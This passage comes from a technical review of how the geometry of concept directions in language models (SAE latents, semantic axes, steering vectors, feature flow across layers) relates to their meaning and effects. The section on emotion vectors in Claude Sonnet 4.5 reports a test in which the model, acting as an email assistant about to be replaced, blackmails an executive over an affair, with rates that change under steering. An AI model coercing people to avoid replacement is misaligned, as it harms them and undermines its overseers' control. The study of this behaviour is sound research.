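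Some dense latents track quantities that apply to every token, such as distance from the start of the sentence. Others relate to the model's uncertainty about the next token. In layer 25, latents 13748 and 14325 form an antipodal pair whose combined activation closely follows this uncertainty, and removing the direction of latent 14325 changes the uncertainty considerably. A quantity like this is always present and can be above or below its average, so a standard SAE has to divide it between two latents, and in this case their opposite directions do correspond to the two ends of one scale.

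Other dense pairs do not have fixed, opposite meanings. In layer 12, latents 7541 and 2009 are active on long stretches of text, and the active latent often switches from one to the other when the topic changes. In one text, 7541 was active on facts about casinos and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another, they seemed to follow healthcare and a press conference. The topics in each text are not opposites, and a label based on the first text would be wrong for the second.

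Steering experiments support this reading. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent of a pair and had an AI judge compare the continuation with texts that activate each latent. For 7541 and 2009, the judge found 4% of the comparisons unclear when the examples came from the same text as the prompt, and 71% when they came from other texts. The direction may record which of two topics is current, though Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

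### The most opposed and the most aligned latents

Latents labelled with opposite concepts, such as happiness and sadness, don't consistently point in opposite directions in the Gemma Scope SAEs for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Across 20 pairs of opposites, the average cosine was close to that of random pairs of latents. The most extreme cosines in these SAEs belong to latents with very different labels.

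| Layer | Cosine | Label of one latent | Label of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.99 | "Great" in phrases and titles | Questions about measurements |
| 10 | −0.96 | Sports injuries | Celestial bodies |
| 20 | −0.99 | The beginning of a text | Technical jargon |
| 10 | 0.92 | Weather and outdoor conditions | Scientific terminology |
| 20 | 0.83 | The word "the" | Repeated uses of "the" |

Chance can't explain these values. Each SAE has about 134 million pairs of latents, but if the directions were random, even the most extreme pair in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.12 or −0.12. The latents in each pair are therefore related in some way, even if the relationship isn't apparent from their labels.

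The labels may be wrong, since AI models write them from a few example texts. Dense latents are common in these SAEs, and some of the most opposed latents could well be dense. A few examples would be a poor guide to what a dense latent tracks, so one labelled "sports injuries" might have little to do with sport. Either way, a strongly negative cosine between two labelled latents doesn't justify treating their labels as opposites.

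### Latents that are active together

The angle between two latents is a poor guide to whether their meanings are opposed, but it gives some indication of when they are active. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which latents were active in the same block of 256 tokens. They then grouped the latents once by how often they were active together and once by the cosines between their decoder directions.

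The two groupings agreed much more than expected by chance. When Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of the cosine groups, the real agreement was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled results. They also had a classifier use a latent's decoder direction to predict which latents it tended to be active with. The classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher than with random directions.

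These figures show that the effect is real but not how strong it is, because with so many latents even a slight tendency would be many standard deviations from chance. The groups were also very broad. When Li and colleagues divided the latents into two, one group was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. A third group separated short messages and dialogue from long scientific papers. A latent's direction is therefore a guide to the kind of document it is active on, but its nearest neighbour isn't necessarily a closely related concept.

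In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) explain why a network would place such features close together. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, interference is mostly harmful, so features spread out. But interference between two features can help if they often occur together. Prieto and colleagues listed which of 10,000 words occurred in each of many Wikipedia passages, and trained networks to compress and then rebuild the lists. A passage that contains *December* is more likely to contain *Christmas*, so giving the two words' directions a positive dot product lets each help rebuild the other.

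The same method arranged the months in a circle, with seasonal words next to the months they occur with. If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions to *Christmas* cancel, so the network does not treat a calendar as a text about Christmas.

The angles also depend on how much the network can store. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues used twelve features whose correlations formed a circle, like those of the months, and varied only the number of dimensions.

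| Dimensions | How the network arranged the twelve features |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | In a circle that follows their correlations |
| 6 to 10 | In antipodal pairs |
| 12 | At right angles to one another |

If the features are evenly spaced around a circle in two dimensions, neighbours have a cosine of 0.87. In twelve dimensions the same neighbours have a cosine of 0, although they are just as strongly correlated. The angle between two features therefore depends on how many dimensions the network has available as well as on how the features are related.

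Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also favours clusters. To store d features separately and filter out the interference, a network needs a vector of length about 1 for each, so their squared lengths add up to about d. If it relies on the correlations to fit the features into m dimensions, the total is only about m. In the networks trained on Wikipedia, words with related meanings formed clear groups at 200 dimensions. The groups were weaker at 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them. Language models are usually trained with weight decay, which may be one reason for the clusters in their SAEs.

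### Related latents in a larger dictionary

Clusters can also come from the SAE itself. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose that a model's representations consist of basic directions, which they call atoms. An SAE with too few latents has to combine several atoms into one latent, which they call a molecule. Latents that contain the same atom will point in similar directions.

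They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the outputs of two text-embedding models, and examined latents that detect the first letters of a text. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the one for texts beginning with *ab* was roughly 0.85 times an atom for *ab* plus 0.36 times an atom for the letter *a*. The latent for *ap* was 0.84 times its own atom plus 0.34 times the atom for *a*. If the three atoms are at right angles, the cosine between the two latents is

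(0.36 × 0.34) / (0.92 × 0.91) = 0.15

where 0.92 and 0.91 are the lengths of the two vectors. Without the shared atom for *a*, the cosine would be 0.

Larger dictionaries should therefore separate the atoms and reduce the cosines. Peng and colleagues compared all 231 pairs of latents for prefixes beginning with *a*. The median cosine was 0.144 in an SAE with about 32,000 latents and 0.008 in one with about 131,000. Some closely related pairs, such as *ap* and *ad*, can have negative cosines in the larger SAE. Dictionary size doesn't change how closely the prefixes are related, so a cosine near zero between two latents doesn't show that their concepts are unrelated.

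Dictionary size may not be the only cause. The smaller SAE used 64 latents per text and the larger one 128, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that allowing too few active latents also produces molecules. In a related test, they found that latents for a whole family, such as all texts beginning with *a*, disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and returned in larger ones. This no longer happened when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest.

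They apply the same idea to a well-known cluster in an SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. All three may contain an atom for San Francisco. If so, the cluster should largely disappear in an SAE with enough latents and enough of them active at once. If instead the features are close together in the network itself because they occur in the same texts, as in the experiments of Prieto and colleagues, they should stay close together in a better SAE. The prefix results favour the shared-atom explanation for one family of spelling features, but Peng and colleagues have yet to test that explanation on the internal activations of a language model.

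## Steering along axes built from opposite words

A semantic axis is a direction from one end of a scale to the other, such as from *ugly* to *beautiful*. Words like *hot* and *cold* may be close together, but the difference between them can still be a useful direction. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 such axes in Llama and Qwen models. The cosines between the axes matched the associations people make between the scales and predicted the side effects of steering. This is the strongest evidence that angles between concept directions can be informative.

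### Building an axis

Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales between two opposites, such as soft and hard. Kozlowski and Boutyline used a recent survey of this kind, in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words. Each word received an average of 24 ratings on each scale.

They then built a vector for each word inside the models. They ran four short prompts about the word, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations over all tokens and prompts. The activations came from layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. Each axis is the average difference between ten pairs of opposites, such as *good* − *bad* and *great* − *terrible*:

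axis = (1/10) Σ (positive word − negative word)

If two opposites have the vectors c + d and c − d, as in the section on opposite words, subtracting the second from the first removes the shared part c and leaves 2d. It also removes any offset that all activations share, so this offset can't inflate the cosines between axes.

One pair would not be enough, because *great* and *terrible* differ in more than how good they are. Suppose each difference has a common part of length 1, the same for all ten pairs, and an individual part of length 2, at right angles to the common part and to the other individual parts. A single difference then has a cosine of 1/√5 = 0.45 with the common part. Averaging the ten differences shrinks the individual part to 2/√10 = 0.63 and raises the cosine to 0.85.

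### Agreement with human ratings

A word's position on an axis is the dot product of its vector with the axis. Across the 360 words, the correlation between these positions and people's average ratings was above 0.3 on every scale and above 0.8 on the best ones. The correlations were slightly higher in the 3B model than in the 70B model.

The scales are also correlated. For example, people who call something soft also tend to call it kind. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the cosine between two axes closely followed the correlation between the two scales in the survey. An earlier paper, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), found the same for axes built from input embeddings, using 301 of the words and 28 scales. In Gemma 3 12B, the cosines correlated with the survey correlations at 0.76. Many of the cosines were below 0.05, but many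 others were between 0.1 and 0.3.

In the survey, three components explain most of the variation across all 32 scales. Psychologists usually interpret them as evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). In the models, three components explain over 45% of the variance among the axes in the 3B model and over 33% in the 70B model. They would explain only about 9% if the axes were all at right angles.

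The first component corresponded to good versus bad in both the survey and the models. The second and third components did not match well individually between the survey and the models, but the three together defined similar subspaces. Many of the cosines may therefore reflect the good–bad dimension more than any specific link between two scales. For example, beautiful–ugly and kind–cruel could have a positive cosine only because both run from good to bad.

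The 2025 study also tested whitening, the change of coordinates behind the causal inner product, and found that it lowered the average correlation between the words' positions and the human ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that the overlaps between axes carry meaning and that whitening removes some of it. This is compatible with the work of Park and colleagues, who wanted right angles between concepts that can vary separately. Softness and kindness can vary separately even though people associate them, so the two approaches, which have different purposes, give them different angles.

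### Side effects in proportion to the cosine

To test steering, Kozlowski and Boutyline prompted the models to choose which of two opposites was more associated with a word, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They then pushed the word's activation along one axis, by about a third of the activation's length, and repeated the question for the other 31 scales. In their illustration, steering *piano* towards *beautiful* also makes the model more likely to choose *soft*. They changed the activations only where the word appeared in the prompt, so the steering could affect the answer only through the model's representation of the word.

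The side effects were roughly proportional to the cosine between the two axes, in both direction and size. Changing the words' input embeddings produced the same pattern in the 2025 study. In Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, the side effects averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned axes.

A linear model predicts these side effects. If later layers read softness along a vector g, adding α times the steering vector f changes the reading by α(g·f), which is α times the cosine of g and f when both have length 1. A cosine of 0.3 therefore gives a side effect 30% as large as the effect of adding α times g, and a cosine of −0.3 gives one of the same size in the opposite direction. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a result that fits this model. Steering with the nervousness vector had a smaller effect on carelessness than on nervousness, and the vectors for the two traits had a cosine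 of 0.60.

The later layers are nonlinear, but for small changes they act approximately like a linear readout, with the gradient of the answer in place of g. This gradient need not point along an axis built from word vectors, so the proportional side effects are an empirical finding about these models. They suggest that the later layers read softness roughly along the soft–hard axis.

Negative cosines are also useful here. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) measured the cosines between directions for five personality traits. The cosines for agreeableness were as follows.

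| Other trait | Cosine with agreeableness |
|---|---|
| Openness | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 |
| Extraversion | 0.25 |
| Neuroticism | −0.55 |

Neuroticism would come last in a list of agreeableness's nearest neighbours, but the linear model predicts that steering towards agreeableness would lower neuroticism by more than it would change any other trait on the list.

The sign of the cosine between two axes has no meaning until we choose which end of each axis to call positive. If beautiful–ugly has a cosine of 0.3 with soft–hard, then ugly–beautiful has a cosine of −0.3 with it. The signs of cosines between the signed latents in the previous section depend on the same kind of choice. With three axes, the product of the three pairwise cosines does not depend on which ends we call positive, because reversing one axis changes the sign of two of them. The product of the signs similarly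 determines whether a triangle of friends and enemies is balanced.

One limit of the test is that steering was about ten times weaker in the 70B model than in the 3B model. Both the intended effects and the side effects were weaker, so Kozlowski and Boutyline attribute the difference to the larger model's greater resistance to steering, not to more independent axes.

Probabilities also respond nonlinearly. Raising the log-odds of an answer by 1 moves a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 1% only to 2.7%. In Qwen3 1.7B, many side effects looked close to zero because the model already gave its answers probabilities near 0% or 100%, and this pattern disappeared when Kozlowski and Boutyline measured log-odds instead. Finally, they tested only the choice between two adjectives for a single word, which is much simpler than most behaviour researchers want to steer.

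### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied similar directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To build a vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed directions that varied a lot in neutral text.

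Fear and anxiety had similar vectors, while the vectors for joy and sadness had a negative cosine similarity. The first principal component explained 26% of the variance and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The second explained 15% and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or intensity. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) cites work that found a similar arrangement in Llama and Qwen.

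The negative cosine between joy and sadness depends partly on the method. Subtracting the average over all emotions puts the origin in the middle of them, so pleasant and unpleasant emotions tend to end up on opposite sides. Park's team used a different origin and inner product and found a positive cosine for the same two emotions. Kozlowski and Boutyline's axes don't depend on the origin because each is a difference between word vectors.

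Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether an emotion vector's correlation with the model's preferences predicts how steering with it changes those preferences. They asked the model to choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, as used to rate chess players. They then measured how strongly each vector's activation on the activities correlated with their scores. Next, they steered with 35 of the vectors while the model read half of the activities. The *blissful* vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the *hostile* vector lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the correlations with the original scores predicted the steering effects well (r = 0.85).

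Opposite emotions didn't always have opposite effects. In one test, the model acted as a company's email assistant and learned that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. The table shows the blackmail rates after steering at a strength of 5% of the typical activation length.

| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
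|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

These two vectors behaved as opposites. But adding the *happy* vector and adding the *sad* vector both reduced blackmail. The linear model can't explain this if happy and sad point in exactly opposite directions. Either they share a component that reduces blackmail, or the response is curved and blackmail is most likely at some point between them. Anger clearly had a curved effect. Adding a little increased blackmail, but adding more led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten.

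The cosine between two directions can also vary by layer. The cosines between Claude's emotion vectors were fairly stable from the early-middle layers onwards, but *ORBIT* (2026) found that the directions for two attributes, such as two tones of voice, could be nearly at right angles in one layer and strongly opposed in another. To predict side effects, researchers should therefore measure the cosine in the layer where they steer.

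### When one vector represents its examples badly

A steering vector is an average over many examples and can represent them badly. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun tested steering on 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference, over 250 prompts, between Llama 2 7B Chat's activations when the prompt was paired with an answer that shows the behaviour and when it was paired with one that doesn't.

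Steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the test prompts, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. It worked better, and failed less often, when the individual difference vectors had a higher average cosine with the steering vector.

We can estimate these cosines from the vectors' lengths. Let s be the steering vector, and suppose that all the differences have the same length L. The average of their dot products with s is s·s = |s|², because s is their average. Dividing by both lengths gives

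average cosine = |s|² / (L|s|) = |s| / L

In the most steerable datasets, the differences were on average about twice as long as the steering vector, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.5. In the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, so the cosine was below about 0.25 and most of each difference cancelled out in the average.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested the same predictor in six newer models and 38 datasets. Its correlation with the effect of steering ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. A signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations, predicted the effect slightly better overall.

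They also created artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of a concept. Both measures tracked the cosine between the steering vector and the true direction, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.91. Neither tracked the largest cosine between any two features in the artificial data. The measures therefore seem to indicate how accurately the average recovers a direction, rather than how much that direction overlaps with others.

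But high agreement between examples does not guarantee good steering. Braun built vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. Adding instructions to show or avoid the behaviour made the differences agree much more closely, but the vectors did not steer better. One likely reason is that every difference then includes the effect of the instruction. The average cosine is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours than for comparing kinds of prompt.

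Steering vectors for the same behaviour can have similar average effects while pointing in very different directions. When the vectors came from different kinds of prompt, the cosine similarity between them was as low as 0.07.

### Side effects that the cosine misses

The cosine predicted side effects much less well in a broader test. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, refusal and disclosing uncertainty, in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They steered each model towards one behaviour at a time as it answered open-ended prompts. Another AI model then scored the answers for all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale.

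Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs had a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points. The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of five alternative similarity measures explained 23%. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its effect on refusal, so a low cosine does not show that steering is safe.

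Side effects depend on which behaviour researchers steer. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. A symmetric measure such as the cosine gives the same value in both directions, so it cannot predict both signs correctly.

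This is possible in the linear model if the direction that changes a behaviour differs from the direction later layers read it along. Suppose behaviours A and B have the following vectors.

| Behaviour | Steering vector | Readout vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Each steering vector raises its own behaviour by 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. Steering towards A raises B by 0.6, but steering towards B lowers A by 0.2 (0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2).

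Ong and colleagues used this distinction to make better predictions. They trained a probe to detect each behaviour in a later layer, and a matrix W to predict that layer's activations from those in the layer they steered. If v is the steering vector for one behaviour and r is the probe for another, the predicted side effect is r·Wv. They trained both r and W on ordinary text, without steering. The table shows the average rank correlation between the predicted and measured side effects of a new steering vector.

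| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Steering vector and probe, without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Steering vector and probe, with W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the side effects of the closest steering vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Repeating the measurement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The fourth method also relies on cosines. It finds the behaviour whose steering vector is closest to the new one and assumes that both have the same side effects. This works better because similar inputs to a linear map give similar outputs, whatever W and r are. So a high cosine between two steering vectors is better evidence that they have the same side effects than that steering towards one behaviour increases the other. But the method requires measured side effects for the other behaviours, and measuring them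 took about 128,000 steered answers per model.

Kozlowski and Boutyline may have found a closer match because their test was simpler. They built each axis from words like the model's answer choices, so the axis was probably close to the direction that determined the answer. Ong and colleagues measured behaviour across whole answers, where many other properties can affect the score.

Putting steering vectors at right angles to each other doesn't prevent side effects either. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, did this with vectors for personality traits in a Llama and a Mistral model. Steering one trait still changed others, and the vectors sometimes became less effective. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* also reports that forcing right angles made steering much less effective, and suggests that the traits rely on shared components that the model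 needs.

Readout vectors can explain the remaining side effects. Suppose the steering vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but later layers read B along (0.5, 1). Steering towards A then raises B by 0.5, even though the two steering vectors are at right angles. To leave B unchanged, a vector must be at right angles to B's readout vector. One such vector is (1, −0.5), which has a cosine of −0.45 with B's steering vector. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues likewise report in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) that intervening on one direction can still affect another at right angles to it.

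## Features that cause one another without pointing the same way

The cosine between two steering vectors can predict side effects poorly, partly because later layers may read a behaviour along a different direction from the one that changes it. The same problem arises when researchers trace how SAE latents in one layer affect latents in the next. One common method links latents whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity. In a causal test on a small language model, most pairs with high cosines had strong effects, but about nine in ten of the strong effects were between pairs with lower cosines.

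### Matching latents between layers

Each layer of a language model adds two vectors to the residual stream, one from its attention heads and one from a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Researchers can train separate SAEs on the residual stream before the layer, on each of these two outputs, and on the residual stream after the layer. Each SAE has its own dictionary, so latent 500 in one does not correspond to latent 500 in another.

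*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) connects the dictionaries by comparing decoder directions. For each latent in the residual stream after a layer, the researchers find the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity in each of the other three SAEs. They interpret the results as follows, using different thresholds for each layer.

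| Best match before the layer | Best match in the attention or MLP output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The layer passed the feature on |
| High | High | The layer processed an existing feature |
| Low | High | The layer created the feature |
| Low | Low | Cosine similarity doesn't explain the feature |

Repeating this for every layer gives a chain of latents through the model. One chain in Gemma 2 2B concerns particle physics. In layer 7, a latent for particle physics measurements has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP latent for datasets and classification, and 0.30 with an earlier latent for dark matter detection. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the MLP added the theme of measurement to an existing physics feature.

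They also tested whether the matches were causes by removing a matched latent's contribution and checking whether the later latent stayed active. Removing the best match switched the later latent off much more often than removing a random one of the five best matches. But in many cases, once none of its matches was active, the later latent was about as likely to stay active as to switch off, so the method was missing other causes. In Gemma, the largest group of active latents had no active match to begin with.

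Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) also tried decoder cosines in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, but found them less useful on their own. They noted that the organisation of the residual stream may change from layer to layer, and that comparing weights ignores which latents are active on real text. They instead linked latents in GPT-2 small by how often and how strongly the latents were active together over 10 million tokens. This let them follow a latent for panic through the first six layers, with a correlation of at least 0.96 at each step.

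Some latents depended on combinations of earlier latents. A latent for mentions of Estonia was almost never active unless two earlier latents for Baltic places were both active, like an AND gate. Others resembled OR gates, where either of two earlier latents was enough.

These statistics don't establish causes either. When Balcells and colleagues removed earlier latents one at a time, higher correlations were only weakly associated with larger effects. This test can also miss causes, because if either of two latents is enough to activate a third, removing just one may have no effect.

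### Removing an update latent

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested decoder cosines against causal effects in Pythia-160M. They looked for triples consisting of a *state* latent in the residual stream after layer 7, an *update* latent in the output of layer 8's MLP, and a *target* latent in the residual stream after layer 8.

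They first measured whether the state and the update together predict the target better than their separate effects would suggest. To compute the score, they took the target's average strength when both are active, subtracted its average when the state is active and its average when the update is active, added its overall average, and divided the result by the target's standard deviation. Suppose these averages are 2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and the standard deviation is 0.5. The score is (2 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1)/0.5 = 2.8. If the separate effects added up, the target would average 0.6 when both are active, and the score would be 0.

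Testing every combination would take far too long. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that even in a small biology model, removing each of 4,065 latents in turn took 17.7 hours on one computer. Droste and colleagues began with 199 million candidate triples from 20 million tokens and kept 262,735 after filtering out those with too little data.

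They then found tokens where both the state and the update were active, subtracted the update latent's contribution from the MLP output, and measured the change in the target. They called an effect strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations in either direction, and 38,125 triples met this standard.

The next table shows how well the cosine between the decoder directions of the update and the target identifies these triples. Precision is the share of selected triples that have strong effects. Recall is the share of all strong effects that the selection includes.

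| Cosine between update and target | Triples selected | Strong effects | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.7 | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% | 5.9% |
| At least 0.5 | 5,855 | 3,876 | 66.2% | 10.2% |
| Any | 262,735 | 38,125 | 14.5% | 100% |

Strong effects occurred in 14.5% of all triples but in 70.2% of those with a cosine of at least 0.7, so a high cosine is good evidence of a link. A cosine below 0.7 is only weak evidence against one, because 13.8% of the triples in that range still had strong effects.

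Only 1.2% of the triples reach this threshold, so even if all of them had strong effects, recall would be only 8.4%.

Droste and colleagues also count a triple as detected if the cosine between the state and the target is high. Still, both this cosine and the update–target cosine were below 0.7 in 88% of the triples with strong effects, and below 0.4 in 62%. But a cosine of 0.4 is large in Pythia's 768 dimensions, about 11 standard deviations above the average for random directions. Most of the missed triples had a state–target cosine near zero and a moderate update–target cosine, so angles may well contain useful information below these thresholds.

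The results for a larger model, Gemma-3-4B, were more favourable to cosine similarity. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 triples with the highest interaction scores, out of 231,198, and found 12,139 strong effects. The update–target and state–target cosines were both below 0.7 in 54% of these and both below 0.4 in 19%. The 30,000 triples with the highest update–target cosines include 68% of these strong effects, compared with 14% for the same number chosen by state–target cosine and 13% expected for a random choice. These percentages may not hold for all the strong effects in Gemma, because Droste and colleagues did not test the triples with lower interaction scores.

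The threshold for a "strong" effect is also lower than it sounds. A latent that is active on 0.3% of tokens, always at strength 1, has a standard deviation of only about 0.055, because it is zero on the rest. Lowering its strength by 11% is therefore a change of two standard deviations. The Pythia SAEs have 33,024 latents with 100 active at a time, so the average latent is active on 0.3% of tokens. Many of the strong effects could thus be modest contributions to a target that has other causes.

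The main test doesn't show that the state latent was necessary, since Droste and colleagues removed only the update. In a smaller experiment, they removed the state and measured the effect on the update. It was strong in 92% of 4,096 pairs, but these were the highest-ranked pairs, not a typical sample.

The study covers one pair of layers in each of two fairly small models. It includes only updates from MLPs, although attention heads also write to the residual stream. It also measures effects on SAE latents, so a strong effect may not change the model's output text.

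### Causes that are too weak alone

Two latents can each have a moderate cosine with a target but activate it only when both are active. Suppose the target activates when an activation's dot product with (1, 0) exceeds 1. Two earlier latents add the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with the target's direction.

| Active latents | Vector added | Dot product with (1, 0) | Target |
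|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | Inactive |
| Second | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | Inactive |
| Both | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | Active |

Removing either latent switches the target off, so both are causes, but a search for cosines of at least 0.7 would find neither. The two causes are also dissimilar to each other, with a cosine of −0.28. Their vectors simply add, and the combined effect comes from the target's threshold.

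With more causes, the cosines can be much lower. If seven latents each add a vector of length 1 whose cosine with the target's direction is 0.15, they contribute a total of 1.05 along that direction, which is enough. A single latent with the same cosine and a strength of 7 would have the same effect, but the cosine doesn't indicate how strongly a latent will be active.

### Writing and reading directions

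Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe a latent as reading from the residual stream along its encoder direction and writing to it along its decoder direction. Whether an earlier latent activates a later one depends on what the earlier one writes and what the later one reads. Comparing their decoder directions leaves out what the later one reads, because it only compares what the two latents write.

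The difference matters even when a latent's read and write directions are fairly similar. Suppose a later latent reads along (0.8, 0.6) and writes along (1, 0), so the cosine between them is 0.8.

| An earlier latent writes | Cosine between decoder directions | Effect on the later latent's reading |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |

The second latent has a considerable effect despite a decoder cosine of 0, and the third has no effect despite a cosine of 0.6. Liu and Deng found that the cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions averaged about 0.8 in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, but only about 0.55 in early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cosine was well below the Gemma values throughout the model.

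Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use both kinds of vector to trace causes. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding its input. The direct contribution of an earlier transcoder latent to a later one's reading is

z × (d · e)

where z is the earlier latent's strength, d is its decoder direction and e is the later latent's encoder direction. The strength depends on the text, but d · e is fixed after training. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same product to trace features in image models.

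This formula also applies to the test in Pythia, because the target's encoder reads the residual stream immediately after the MLP writes to it. Removing an update latent of strength z changes the target's reading by exactly z × (d · e). The change in the target's final strength can differ from this only because the SAE keeps just the 100 largest readings. The strong effects that decoder cosines missed therefore don't all require a special interaction between the state and the update. Many might be predictable from z, d and e alone.

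Latents can also affect one another through attention, regardless of the cosine similarity between their decoder directions, because a head's queries and keys are different kinds of vector. Liu and Deng used the weights to predict which latents direct a particular head's attention. Removing one of these latents typically changed the head's attention about 100 times as much as removing another latent of similar length that was active on the same token.

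A high cosine can also come from overlap that has little effect on a model's predictions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the 50 latents with the largest effects on several models' predictions. It split what each latent writes into a part along the direction in which activations vary most and a part perpendicular to it. In Pythia-160M, removing only the perpendicular part had the same total effect as removing the latents entirely, while removing only the other part had almost no effect. Two latents could therefore have similar decoder directions because of a shared part that hardly affects predictions. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the perpendicular part had 71% of the full effect.

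Latents with related meanings can also have low cosine similarity. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which uses a language model to describe decoder directions, gives two examples. The latents described as "recent events and time" and "recent events" have a cosine of 0.178, and those described as "accessing information or services" and "more information" have a cosine of 0.002. These are selected examples, so they show that such pairs exist but not how common they are.

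### Adding a vector for each combination

If latents for *star* and *coffee* are both active, a standard SAE can only add their decoder directions, so it needs a separate latent to represent *Starbucks*. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, give the decoder an additional vector for each pair and each triple of latents. If latents 1 and 2 have strengths z₁ and z₂, the rebuilt activation is

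z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₁z₂p₁₂

plus a constant and any terms for triples. The vector p₁₂ contributes only when both latents are active, and it can be at right angles to d₁ and d₂. With d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0) and p₁₂ = (0, 0, 1), two latents at strength 1 produce (1, 1, 1), which no combination of d₁ and d₂ can reach. To avoid storing a separate vector for every pair, PolySAE builds them all from a small set of shared directions.

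In GPT-2 small, the length of a pair's vector was almost uncorrelated with how often both latents were active (correlation 0.06). Koromilas and colleagues had an AI model judge 70,000 of the pairs with non-negligible vectors, and 12% received a score above 0.9 for matching the combined concept.

PolySAE's latents were also about 8% better on average than those of standard SAEs at classifying texts when the classifier could use only one latent. But PolySAE did not reconstruct activations more accurately overall, so the extra vectors may help divide concepts between latents without capturing much that a standard SAE misses.

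Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts, and PolySAE did better than a standard SAE on 21. With the latents for *Canada* and *oil*, for example, the model completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with *Keystone XL*. But the researchers added only d₁ + d₂, and left out the pair's own vector p₁₂. The experiment shows that PolySAE learned more useful directions for single latents, but it doesn't test whether the vectors for pairs have the effects their labels suggest. The models had at most about 2 billion parameters.

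### Layers that barely turn the activation

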